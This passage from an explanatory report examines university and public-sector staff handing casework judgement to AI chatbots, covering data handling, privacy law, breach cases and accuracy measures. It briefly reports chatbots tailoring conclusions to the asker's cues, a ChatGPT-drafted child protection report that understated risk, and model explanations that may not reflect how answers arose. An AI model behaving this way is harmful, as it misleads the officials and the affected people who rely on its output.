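# Delegating professional judgement to AI chatbots in universities and other public institutions

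## What it means to delegate professional judgement to a chatbot

Universities, councils, ministries, police forces and courts employ people to make decisions about other people, such as whether a student stays on a course, whether a family still needs a social worker, or who gets a grant. Such a decision is a professional judgement when it takes training to weigh the evidence in the particular case and a named person or body must answer for the outcome. Staff now give parts of this work to language models, which are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and respond to written requests. Delegation means having a model supply some or all of the analysis behind a decision, whether or not a person signs the result.

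Take a plain case. A student fails the year and appeals. The file runs to ninety pages: the appeal form, a doctor's letter, two years of emails, the marks, the department's reply. A university officer uploads it to a chatbot (a language model with a conversational interface) and asks whether the appeal should succeed. The officer could have asked for less. In rising order of what the officer gives away, the requests might be:

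1. Finding passages: "List every place where the student mentions illness."
2. Summarising: "Set out the student's grounds and the department's reply on one page."
3. Classifying or scoring: "Is this appeal strong, arguable or weak?"
4. Recommending with reasons: "Should it succeed? Draft the decision."

An officer who has a chatbot draft a decision is clearly handing over judgement. Having it label an appeal "weak" comes close, since a busy office will read the weak appeals last and fastest. Finding and summarising documents can also involve judgement, even though they look clerical. Suppose an appeal turns on whether the student told the department about an illness before the exam, and the only evidence is an email on page 63 in which the student mentions "not coping since March" but uses no medical terms. If the chatbot's list or summary omits that email, the officer will conclude that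 the student told nobody and reject the appeal, even though every sentence the officer read was true. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Germany and Switzerland, makes the same point about ministries, where an official who checks an answer for false statements can still miss the slant in what it includes and leaves out.

A Canadian child welfare agency worried that some families stayed under supervision longer than they needed to. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) used a language model on local machines to pick out caseworkers' notes relevant to the goals in each family's service plan, and labelled the same notes by hand for comparison. Even this search involves professional judgement, because someone has to decide whether a note is relevant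 to a goal such as "healthy conflict resolution". The tools could signal that a case was progressing or had drifted, but they failed on the cases whose course only a trained social worker would recognise, which is where the practitioners most wanted help.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next token in existing text well, then train it further towards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. When the officer presses enter, the software joins the request, the text of the attached file and the provider's standing instructions into one sequence. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the sequence, and these steps repeat until the answer is complete. Many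 current models generate a long stretch of working text in the same way before the answer.

The model does not check the university's appeal regulations unless somebody has put them in the prompt or connected a search tool. It may not receive the whole file either. Some products cut long documents into pieces and pass on only those that best match the wording of the request, so the model may not receive page 63 when asked about "illness", and the answer will usually give no sign of the omission.

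The same request can produce different answers because the software usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, and one early pick can change the rest of the text. Suppose a model, run many times on one appeal file, recommends allowing the appeal in 60% of runs and dismissing it in the rest. Two officers who each ask once will get opposite recommendations 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). On a clearer file, where 95% of runs agree, the figure is just under 10%. Providers also update their models, and some products add material from a user's earlier conversations, so two colleagues who type the same words may be using different models or sending different input.

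The wording of a prompt can also affect a chatbot's answer. AlgorithmWatch asked a model to answer two emails ahead of a German parliamentary hearing on AI regulation, one from the office of a centre-left politician who favoured strong rules and one from the office of a centre-right politician who feared their cost. Both emails asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model's reply to the first office favoured strong regulation and its reply to the second favoured caution about it, each with "medium" confidence. The emails differed in their stated worries as well as their senders, so the test does not show whether the sender's name alone changed the answer. In a second test, AlgorithmWatch changed only the organisation credited with an argument for nuclear power. The model's rating of the argument fell from 0.78 to 0.58 when the credit went to a foundation known for opposing nuclear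 power. These were small trials, and similar changes elsewhere had no effect. Still, an appeals officer who mentions in the prompt that the student "has appealed twice before" gives the chatbot the same sort of cue.

### How this differs from older automated systems

Public bodies automated decisions long before chatbots. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) places the older systems in three classes. In hand-coded systems, such as the benefits platforms of Florida and Texas, programmers write the rules. In "glass-box" systems, a computer derives the rules from past records, but an expert can still read them. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, for example, scores families from 1 to 20 for risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about the case, and an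 auditor can look up the weights. "Black-box" systems also learn from records, but even experts cannot usefully inspect the result. The paper's example is Amazon's abandoned CV screener, which marked down applicants who mentioned women's colleges.

Opacity predates ChatGPT, and a readable rule can still be a bad one. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that thousands of intersecting rules can be too complex for anyone to understand, and that a neutral-looking rule against applicants unemployed for more than six months may count against women on maternity leave. But when programmers coded such a rule wrongly, the error was the same for everyone the rule covered, and an auditor could find it.

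Chatbots belong to another class, general-purpose systems, which an outside company trains for no particular task. Agentic systems, the last class, can also take actions over many steps. The institution controls neither the training data nor the design of a general-purpose system, and it may rely on the provider's general test results instead of running its own trials. Rystrøm and colleagues give New York City's MyCity chatbot as a cautionary example, because it wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Chatbots also let anyone set up a decision procedure by typing a sentence. In Florida, somebody had to write and install the rule, which then applied to every claimant, whereas the appeals officer's rule is whatever the officer typed that day, and a colleague may type a different one.

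Unlike a risk score, a chatbot will also give reasons when asked, which seems useful to a student who wants to know why an appeal failed. But Rystrøm and colleagues warn that these explanations may not reflect what actually produced the output, and that their fluency may make people more willing to accept them.

### How many staff use it, and on whose authority

Surveys show that many public servants use AI, but estimates of the share vary. *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (Castro, 2026) presents a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, 74% of whom used AI (Euronews, 2026). Google, which sells such tools to governments, sponsored the work. In a survey of 349 Canadian public servants by the consultancy KPMG (2025), 48% used AI tools for work.

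The broadest source on universities is EDUCAUSE's *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education*, an autumn 2025 survey of 1,960 staff, nearly all in the United States. It found that 94% had used AI tools for work in the previous six months. The survey counted any software with some AI features, including Adobe Acrobat, so the figure does not measure chatbot use specifically. At California State University (CSU), the largest public university system in the country, 64% of the 7,349 staff who answered a survey that autumn used AI regularly, according to the university's report *Ahead of the Curve* (2026). Participation was voluntary, and CSU cautions that the respondents may not represent everyone.

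Some staff use a chatbot without permission, some with it, and some because a manager has told them to. The last group seems to be the smallest, as 11% of EDUCAUSE's respondents said their employer required them to use AI. 
In the same survey, 56% had used tools that their institution did not provide. They were not necessarily breaking a rule, since 46% knew of no policy on the matter. Half of KPMG's Canadian users also relied on publicly available tools. In *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations*, a report for the European Commission's research centre, Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues (2026) call this "shadow AI" and describe civil servants who switch between official and outside tools depending on which is more convenient.

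Permission to use a tool may also stop short of the task. UNSW's *Using ChatGPT Edu*, the guidance of the University of New South Wales in Sydney, gives staff a licensed chatbot and tells them not to enter personal, health or confidential information; elsewhere it allows personal information if the people concerned were told of this use or consented, or if staff first remove identifying details. An officer there who uploaded an intact appeal file without the student's knowledge would be using an approved product in an unapproved way. (What separates a personal account from an institutional one, and what happens to the file in each, is a subject of its own.)

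### The campus contracts

Universities have meanwhile been buying chatbot access for all their students and staff. CSU first signed with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in early 2025, in what Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) describes as a $17 million no-bid contract. In May 2026 it renewed for three years at $13 million a year, covering more than 470,000 students and 63,000 faculty and staff (Local News Matters, 2026). The product is ChatGPT Edu, a university version with stronger data protection. However, *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (Torres, 2026) reports that roughly 47% of staff and students had activated their accounts.

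UNSW bought 10,000 staff licences in 2025. In September 2026 it extended its ChatGPT Edu arrangement to 80,000 students and staff, with administrative work among the stated purposes (Lagonsin, 2026, *OpenAI & UNSW Sydney launch ChatGPT Edu for 80,000*). UNSW's own guidance that month still listed access only for staff, emeritus professors and research students, so 80,000 appears to be the number of people the agreement covers, not the number with working accounts. Western Sydney University gave all staff, including casual employees, access to Microsoft's Copilot in July 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Western Sydney University rolls out Copilot to all staff*). The University of Oxford (2025) had opened ChatGPT Edu to all its staff and students in September 2025.

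In September 2026, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) expanded students' access to AI by adding Google's Gemini model to their documents and spreadsheets. Faculty had had access to ChatGPT Edu since autumn 2025, according to the Daily Bruin's *UCLA expands student AI tool access, prompting responsible use, learning concerns* (2026). Farzan noted in *CSU went all-in on AI* (September 2026) that the wider University of California has no single AI product and no mandatory rules on AI.

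### The reasons institutions give

Few of these contracts mention deciding cases. CSU says it is preparing students and staff for the future. The University of Oxford's *All staff and students to have ChatGPT Edu access* argues that many people already use such tools and should do so in a secure environment. Two professors at CSU's Chico campus defended the renewal of CSU's contract on similar grounds, while colleagues who wanted it cancelled objected that ChatGPT Edu was "not designed, trained, or optimized for education".

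The usual reasons for delegating casework are backlogs, cost, speed and consistency. Moon and colleagues describe caseworkers who struggle to find the core of a case in dense notes, an agency that saw each needlessly long case as time taken from another family, and governments that expect productivity gains and lower spending. Markson (2026), in *Civil servants should be more involved in shaping AI adoption, report says*, connects the push for AI in Britain to the government's productivity and efficiency targets.

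The evidence that AI saves time comes mostly from staff's own reports. In the British civil service's 2025 staff survey, a quarter of respondents said AI saved them at least an hour a week (Dunton, 2026, *People Survey 2025*). Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour* puts the share at 57% in the science and technology ministry, but only about 22% in the tax authority and the benefits department, where much of the work consists of individual cases. On cost, only 13% of EDUCAUSE's respondents said their institution was measuring the return on its AI spending.

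Consistency is the most doubtful of the four. A hand-coded rule always treats identical files the same way, but a chatbot does so only if every officer uses the same prompt and the random variation between runs is small. Human officers also disagree with one another, so an institution that wants to claim a gain in consistency has to measure how much both the chatbot's and the officers' decisions vary.

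### How well documented the practice is

There is much better evidence on chatbot use in general than on its use for professional judgement. EDUCAUSE gave respondents a list of 30 uses. Summarising long documents or meetings came third, at 61%, and screening applications came near the bottom, at 6%. The list did not include deciding an appeal, a complaint or a misconduct case, and its summarising category did not separate a committee paper from a student's medical history. Many of the reported university cases concern course materials or essays. Records of staff uploading a whole student file are scarcer, and nobody has a reliable count.

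It is hardly easier to find out how members of government use chatbots. Through a freedom of information request, the magazine *New Scientist* obtained seven simple questions that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT. AlgorithmWatch notes that the government refused later, broader requests as "vexatious". Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often spends an hour or two a day with chatbots to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for the prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

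Even when staff use a licensed account, a student may find little record of the conversation. UNSW tells its staff that ChatGPT Edu is not an official system of record, so a conversation about an appeal enters the university's files only if somebody saves it there.

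## What happens to a confidential file after it is uploaded

When a university officer drags a student's appeal file into a chatbot's window, the browser sends a copy to the provider's servers. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the copy on the way, but the provider has to decrypt it before a model can process it. Most services start the transfer as soon as the user attaches the file, so an officer who closes the window without asking anything has probably still sent it.

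The type of account mostly determines what the provider may do with an uploaded file. An officer opens a personal account alone by accepting the provider's consumer terms. An institutional account comes with a contract between the university and the provider. The university can also run a model on its own machines, so the file does not have to leave its network.

### From upload to answer

Software first extracts the file's text. This may include text the user did not see on screen, such as hidden spreadsheet columns or names under the black boxes of a badly redacted PDF. Products that search long files for relevant passages also build an index. By the time the user types a question, the provider may hold the original file, the extracted text and the index. If the answer quotes the file, it creates another copy of the quoted text.

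The model then processes the text together with the question. Answering does not change the model's internal numbers, so the model does not retain the student's history. Later answers in the same chat can refer to the file only because the software saves the conversation and feeds it to the model again each time. In products that draw on a user's earlier conversations, details of the appeal may also appear in later chats.

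The conversation stays in the officer's chat history. The provider also keeps logs for tracing faults and abuse, and its employees or contractors may read some conversations. If the terms allow it, the provider may later train a new model on the conversation. Only then can the student's file affect a model's internal numbers. Models sometimes reproduce training text word for word. In 2020 researchers led by Nicholas Carlini got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to output real people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. One appeal file is unlikely to resurface this way, but deleting the chat would not remove the file from a model already trained on it.

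The table compares the three arrangements. The providers' terms in it come from Illingworth's *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?*, which compared them in December 2026.

| Step | Personal account | Institutional account | University's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing | Provider's servers, under consumer terms | Provider's servers, under the university's contract | University's servers |
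| Chat history | The officer controls it and the university cannot search it | On Microsoft's Copilot, administrators can search it and set how long it lasts | The university decides whether to keep one |
| Reading by people | Google's reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats | Google rules out human review without permission | The university's technical staff may have access |
| Training | OpenAI may train on chats unless the user switches this off; Anthropic trains on them if the setting is on | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft exclude it by default | Only if the university chooses to |
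| Retention | Claude: up to five years with training on, 30 days with it off. Gemini: up to three years for reviewed chats | Largely the university's choice, within the contract | The university's choice, including backups |

ChatGPT Plus and Claude Max are paid accounts, but they are still personal rather than institutional, and their training terms are the same as for the free versions. Privacy settings do not stop all storage either. Google keeps Gemini chats for around two months even after a user switches the history off.

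An institutional account gives the university more control partly because it keeps more records. Copilot stores both the prompt and the response. *Ook ChatGPT-gesprekken van ambtenaren kunnen openbaar worden via Woo* (Hartholt, 2026) reports that when Dutch officials use ChatGPT or Copilot to prepare policy, their chats can become public under the open government act, and deleting them can have legal consequences. Existing law largely covers such chats, but Dutch public bodies still lack practical guidelines. A student who asks the university for everything it holds about the appeal has a fair chance of getting a Copilot conversation. If the officer used a personal account, the university may not know the conversation exists.

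A university also has to find out whether the product works as the contract describes. In January 2025, Cursor's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365's Copilot* reported that SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities, had tried to establish what personal data Microsoft collected through Copilot and called the company's information "incomplete and incomprehensible". Even a university's own guidance can be misleading. The University of Utah's *ChatGPT at the U* tells staff that ChatGPT Edu does not store individual conversations, but it also lists Projects, a feature for keeping chats and files together.

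Running a model locally removes the outside provider, which is presumably one reason the researchers at the Canadian child welfare agency did it. The university is then responsible for its own security, and the same privacy law applies. Some "in-house" platforms are only partly local. Fontys ICT, part of a Dutch university of applied sciences, tested its own AI gateway for six months with more than 300 users, according to IO+'s *Educational institute must decide for itself which AI it allows* (2025). A gateway is software that the institution places between its staff and a choice of models. It can strip out account details and keep a central log, but the text of the file still goes to a company's servers if the chosen model runs there.

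### What deletion removes

When the officer deletes a chat, it disappears from the screen immediately but stays on the provider's systems for a time. OpenAI's policy has been to erase deleted chats within 30 days unless it must keep them longer for security or legal reasons. In 2025, one of these exceptions applied to nearly everyone with a personal account.

*The New York Times* and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted chat logs as evidence. On 13 May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected and lost. The order covered free and paid personal accounts, the small-business version and most traffic from software developers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. The duty to keep new material ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI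 continued to hold data it had saved between April and September. In November the same judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million consumer conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

If the appeals officer had uploaded the student's file to a personal ChatGPT account in June 2025 and deleted it the same afternoon, OpenAI would still have had to keep the model's answers because of a copyright suit. If the officer had used ChatGPT Edu, the usual deletion rules would have applied. Staff probably seldom considered the suit when choosing which account to use.

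A stored chat can also leak. In March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and, in some cases, the first message of a new one. ChatGPT generates these titles from the chat's content, so the title of an appeals chat might well contain the student's surname and the word "depression". In November 2025 an intruder took names and email addresses of OpenAI's developer customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used. OpenAI reported that no chats were lost, but the breach shows that customers' data can also leak from a provider's suppliers.

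### Eindhoven, New South Wales, Victoria and Washington

In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch city of Eindhoven checked a sample of the data leaving its network and found that staff had uploaded personal data about residents and employees to ChatGPT and other public AI websites. Most of the files came from departments that provide care and support. They included documents under the Youth Act, which governs help for children and families, as well as internal reports and CVs. The council reported the leak to the Dutch data protection authority on 23 October and banned public AI sites the same day. It could not establish how much staff had uploaded in total. According to Illingworth, the broadcaster NOS reported in June 2026 that staff had uploaded more than 1,000 documents in a single month. By then the council had asked OpenAI to delete the files, but OpenAI had not confirmed that it had done so.

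Uploading a thousand documents in a month looks more like a working habit than a lapse by one employee. In *AI in the Workplace*, a law firm's commentary, Westhoeve (2026) attributes the uploads to ignorance and convenience. The council had unusual reason to be careful, because the Dutch data protection authority had placed it under intensified supervision in March 2023, after warnings that it reported data breaches late or not at all and kept data too long. According to PONT Data&Privacy's *Intensified surveillance at Eindhoven municipality terminated* (2025), that supervision ended in October 2025, the same month the council reported the uploads.

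After floods in 2022, the Australian state of New South Wales set up a programme that offered to buy flood-prone homes or help pay to rebuild or raise them. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary worker at the agency in charge, the NSW Reconstruction Authority, uploaded an Excel file of applicants' data to ChatGPT. The file had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows, according to the agency's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, and contained names, addresses, dates of birth, health information and some comments on people's finances. The public heard about the leak only that October, on a public holiday, when the agency initially estimated that it affected up to 3,000 people (iTnews, *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT*). Forensic analysts later put the number at 2,031.

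The NSW Reconstruction Authority found no evidence that a third party had obtained the data, and considers the risk of misuse low. Its account does not explain what the worker wanted from ChatGPT. Among other changes, the Authority afterwards limited manual downloads from its grants system. The worker could give a chatbot thousands of rows only because somebody had been able to export them into one file.

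In Victoria, the harm went beyond disclosure. A child protection worker used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences. The court uses such reports to decide whether a child needs protection. In December 2023, the worker's department reported the incident to the state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), which published its *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* in September 2024. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *GenAI in the workplace* describes the outcome as the first finding by an Australian privacy commissioner on an employee's use of generative AI.

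OVIC found two breaches of Victoria's privacy principles, which require personal information to be both secure and accurate. By entering names and details of the risk assessment, the worker had disclosed them to an overseas company and put them beyond the department's control. The text the chatbot returned was also inaccurate and played down the danger to the child, although the commissioner found that these errors had not changed the court's decision. An institutional account would have dealt with much of the disclosure problem but not the inaccuracy.

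The investigation also found about 100 cases in which staff may have used ChatGPT, according to InnovationAus' *Vic child protection agency ordered to block GenAI tools*. OVIC held the department responsible because its controls were too weak, and ordered it to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection workers. The two-year order also covered Meta AI, Gemini and Copilot (HRD's *ChatGPT-generated report leads to GenAI ban at DFFH*).

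In the American case, Madhu Gottumukkala uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, when he was acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the government's civilian networks. None of the documents was classified, but some were marked "for official use only", a label for sensitive information that is not for release. Gottumukkala had permission to use the app. Politico's *Trump's acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files into a public version* reports, citing officials, that he had asked for special access soon after he arrived, when the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, blocked ChatGPT for its other employees. Gulf News' *Indian-origin US cyber agency chief uploaded sensitive files to ChatGPT* reports that the uploads set off internal security alerts and a departmental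 review.

CISA described the permission as "short-term and limited". In a letter of 5 February 2026, Senator Charles Grassley asked the agency what those words had covered, requested a list of every uploaded document, and asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing them (Grassley, 2026). The documents were contracts rather than personal case files, so this episode is weaker evidence about casework than the others. But it shows that an exemption can let someone use an outside tool without settling which documents they may upload.

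Eindhoven and CISA caught these uploads on their own networks. An officer who emails an appeal file home and uploads it from a private laptop would leave much less for a network check to find. Rumours can't replace such checks because they may be false. According to van Dongen (2026), in *AI, oh my*, a report early in 2026 that a lecturer at Fontys had uploaded student data to ChatGPT turned out to be untrue, but colleagues had already responded to it in print.

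Breach reports to regulators suggest that the four cases are ordinary. *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026), from the Danish data protection authority, Datatilsynet, describes many reports from public bodies and companies whose staff had pasted or uploaded citizens' data into public AI tools. Some staff had used forbidden tools, and others had used permitted tools for data that the rules excluded. Most of the organisations already had guidelines and had worked to publicise them.

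### What European law requires before the upload

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's data protection law, and Britain has kept a close copy. Under the GDPR, the controller is the body that decides why and how to use personal data, which in the appeal is the university. A processor is an outside body that handles the data on the controller's instructions, under a contract that must cover security, confidentiality, subcontractors and what happens to the data when the service ends.

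With an institutional account, the provider normally acts as the university's processor under a contract. With a personal account, the university has no such contract, and the provider may use the file for its own purposes, such as training. An officer who uploads a student's file to a personal account has disclosed it to another organisation, usually without authority. The Dutch data protection authority treats such uploads as data breaches, meaning access to personal data that nobody permitted or intended. Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, mentions two reports the authority received, one about medical data and the other about a telecom employee who had entered a file of customers' addresses. A controller that learns of a breach must notify the regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people concerned.

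The university needs a lawful basis for using personal data. When a public university hears an appeal, this is usually the performance of a public task, and the processing must be necessary for that task. An officer must read the file, but saving that officer an afternoon does not automatically make it necessary to send all ninety pages to a chatbot company.

The doctor's letter is subject to stricter rules because it contains health data, one of the GDPR's special categories. These also include data on ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation, and the law forbids their use unless a listed exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but a student whose place depends on the appeal may not feel free to refuse. A university is more likely to rely on a national law that allows the use of such data for reasons of substantial public interest, and it would have to check that the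 law covers uploading the letter.

Before processing that is likely to put people at high risk, the controller must also carry out a data protection impact assessment. This is a written account of what it plans to do, why that is necessary, what could go wrong for the people concerned and how it will reduce the danger. A single upload might not trigger the duty. An appeals office that adopts a chatbot for every case, medical letters included, probably would. (The GDPR's rules on automated decisions are separate and concern what the university does with the answer.)

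Datatilsynet, the Danish data protection regulator, opened a case on the municipality of Kerteminde in June 2026 after press coverage of its use of AI. It found that Kerteminde had assessed the risks of its approved tool in general terms, restricted its computers to that tool, and told staff not to use it for casework or personal data. The regulator still stressed the need for suitable safeguards, including technical ones where necessary, because instructions and prohibitions are generally not enough on their own. It then closed the case without ruling on the rest of the municipality's risk assessment. More broadly, it wants organisations that handle a lot of personal data to add technical barriers where they can and to check that the barriers work, for example by logging staff's use of AI and inspecting samples, the kind of check that revealed Eindhoven's leak.

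### American student records

In the United States, the main law on student files is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA). It bars institutions that receive federal education funding from disclosing identifiable information in a student's records without written consent, subject to exceptions. The exception relevant to chatbots lets a "school official" with a legitimate educational interest see the records. An outside company can count as a school official if it does work the institution would otherwise give to its own employees, the institution directly controls how the company uses and keeps the records, and the company does not use the data for other purposes or pass it on without authority.

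A university's contract for an institutional account can meet these conditions, but a personal account probably can't, because the university has no control over it. Students have little power to enforce the rule themselves, because the Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that they cannot sue under FERPA. They can complain to the Department of Education instead.

Universities with the same product have set different limits on what data staff may enter. The University of Utah calls ChatGPT Edu safer than a personal account and assures staff that OpenAI does not train on their data, yet it restricts the tool to public data, which excludes all student appeals. The University of New South Wales, as described earlier, allows some personal information under certain conditions.

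### Students' own work and the Turnitin dispute

If the appeal is about a mark, the file may include the student's essay. Students normally own the copyright in what they write, and uploading the essay makes a copy. The University of British Columbia's *Can I get ChatGPT to grade for me?* warns that putting students' work into online AI services could violate their intellectual property, and advises staff not to enter student data into any tool that stores it. It explains that most such tools store what users enter in order to train on it. This explanation fits personal accounts better than institutional ones, but the advice would rule out both.

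Turnitin, whose software checks essays for plagiarism, has kept large amounts of student work for decades. Four American school students sued its owner over the practice, but in 2009 a federal appeals court held that archiving essays to detect copying was fair use, partly because that purpose was quite different from the one they were written for. The ruling did not address AI training.

In 2026 Turnitin planned a new version of its user licence, due on 14 July, that would have allowed AI services to train on the work students submitted. British universities responded together. *University of Glasgow Assures Students No Submitted Work Will Be Used* (Gargan, 2026) reports that Glasgow said the change would breach its contract and lead it to stop using the platform. Turnitin then confirmed in writing that no submitted work would be used for training, and in October Glasgow assured its students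 that this held "now or in the future".

The University of Southampton understood the position differently. It said the change had been postponed, noted that Turnitin still intended to revisit it the following year, and announced that it would not renew its contract after the 2026/27 academic year. Both universities may be right, since Glasgow relies on its own data protection agreement, while Southampton was looking at Turnitin's general plans for its licence. In either case, students depended on their universities, because a student who has to submit an essay through Turnitin to get a mark cannot realistically refuse the licence. A chatbot provider can likewise propose new terms after years of files have built up on its servers, and a university that has the old terms in a signed agreement can hold the provider to them for as long as that agreement lasts.

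### Removing the names

Many guidelines let staff upload a file once they have removed the identifying details. This can work for a spreadsheet of exam marks, but an appeal is harder to anonymise because it tells one person's story.

Suppose a university has 30,000 students and the officer deletes the name, student number and address from the file. The file still shows that the student is in her second year of nursing, which leaves perhaps 150 people. It also shows that she is repeating the year, which leaves ten, and that her mother died in March, which leaves only her. A stranger at the provider might not be able to name her, but anyone in the nursing department could. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that facts as ordinary as postcode, sex and date of birth were together enough to single out 87% of people in the United States.

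Privacy law can still cover a file after the names are removed. FERPA protects details that would let a reasonable person in the school community, with no personal knowledge of the events, identify the student. Under the GDPR, data without names is still personal data in the university's hands if the university can link it to the student. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that such data might not count as personal for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. This could reduce the chatbot provider's duties, but the university still has to account for the upload.

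People also make mistakes when they redact. Dutch councils are supposed to black out private information before they publish documents. *Dutch councils still publishing residents' personal data* (Quell, 2026) reports that journalists found hundreds of published documents with personal data still in them, including 255 that contained residents' citizen service numbers. The data protection authority thinks the true number is probably higher. Officials knew the public would read these documents, so an officer hurriedly preparing a file for a chatbot in private is unlikely to do better.

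Thorough redaction can also remove facts needed to judge the case. If the appeal depends on whether the student reported an illness before the exam, the officer cannot remove the dates or the illness and still get a useful answer. Replacing the name with "Student A" does not make the file anonymous, but it is still worth doing because a casual reader, or anyone who sees a leaked chat title, learns less.

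### Relying on the contract

A good institutional contract bars the provider from training on uploaded files, limits who may read them and gives the university a say in when they are deleted. Such a contract would have helped in all four of the cases above. But it governs only what the provider does with a file, and the university still has to justify sending it.

The GDPR requires personal data to be relevant and limited to what is necessary for its purpose. An officer checking whether the appeal arrived before the deadline needs only the form and the regulations. Uploading the doctor's letter as well is excessive, even if the provider deletes it within the hour. A licensed account might have kept the New South Wales spreadsheet out of any training data, but the worker would still have needed a reason to send the health details of people who had asked for help with their homes.

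Sending less of the file is easy when the question is narrow, but much harder when the officer wants the chatbot to find whatever matters in it. The officer has to know which pages are irrelevant, and the email on page 63, with the words "not coping since March", looks irrelevant until somebody reads it. An officer who goes through all ninety pages to decide what to upload has already done much of the work the chatbot was supposed to save.

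## How accurately language models read, summarise and sort documents

Suppose a university's appeals office gives a model 100 old appeal files that it is allowed to upload, and asks whether each student told the department about an illness before the exam. An experienced officer has already answered the same question for each file, so the office can compare the model's answers with the officer's. Most published figures on how well models read come from some version of this comparison.

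### Measuring agreement with a professional

Imagine that the comparison came out like this:

| | Officer: student told the department | Officer: student did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: student told the department | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Model: student did not | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Recall is the share of the officer's "told" files that the model also found, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of the model's "told" files that the officer agrees with, here 16 of 24, or 67%. The four files the model missed belong to students who may lose an appeal they should have won. If somebody checks the model's results, the eight extra files mostly just take up the officer's time. Many reports combine the two figures into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which here is 0.73 out of 1. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, although a missed file may do far more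 damage than an extra one.

The officer and the model agree on 88 of the 100 files, but a model that answered "did not" every time would agree on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. If both had answered at random in the same overall proportions, they would have agreed on "told" in 4.8% of files (0.24 × 0.20) and on "did not" in 60.8% (0.76 × 0.80), a total of 65.6%. Kappa divides the actual gain over chance by the largest possible gain: (0.88 − 0.656) ÷ (1 − 0.656) = 0.65. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the model that always answers "did not".

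A kappa of 0.65 counts as "substantial" agreement on one common scale but only "moderate" on a stricter one, according to the British Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). The department also warns that kappa falls when most cases belong to one category. If half of the 100 files had contained a message about illness, the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.76.

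The precision and recall figures are also accurate only if the officer is right. Some of the model's eight extra files may contain a message that the officer overlooked.

### Sorting consultation responses

The most detailed public-sector tests concern consultations, in which a British ministry asks the public about a plan and may get tens of thousands of written responses. Analysts draw up a list of themes, then mark which ones each response raises. The government's Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult for this work, and the Department for Transport built another, CAT, with the Alan Turing Institute. In both, the software proposes themes, staff edit the list, and language models then label the responses one at a time. DSIT's *Consult*, the science and technology ministry's official record of the tool, says that Consult also rewords themes that imply agreement or disagreement, so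 that the final list is neutral.

French, Ryall and colleagues (2026), in *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*, tested the AI tool Consult on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures and found that it ranked the themes almost exactly as expert reviewers did. In a later test on a review of the water industry, Consult sorted the responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. In the largest test, on a consultation about health and disability benefits, 125 people reviewed the tool's labels (Incubator for AI, *Consult Evaluation*, 2025).

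| Consultation | Responses | F1, Consult against reviewers | F1, reviewers against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | about 2,000 received | 0.76 | not measured |
| Water industry | over 50,000 received | 0.79 and 0.82 (two groups) | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 87,738 reviewed | 0.816 | 0.710 |

In the last two tests, Consult matched the reviewers better than they matched each other. The design of the benefits test made that result likely. Every reviewer started from Consult's labels and edited them, so each reviewer's version differed from Consult's by one set of edits and from another reviewer's by two. Reviewers changed the labels on 27% of responses. If two reviewers did so independently, both would leave a given response unchanged only 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73), and they would agree with each other less often than with Consult unless they often made identical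 edits. Reviewers may also have accepted plausible labels because they were already on the screen. The median check took 19 seconds, although most responses were only a few dozen words long.

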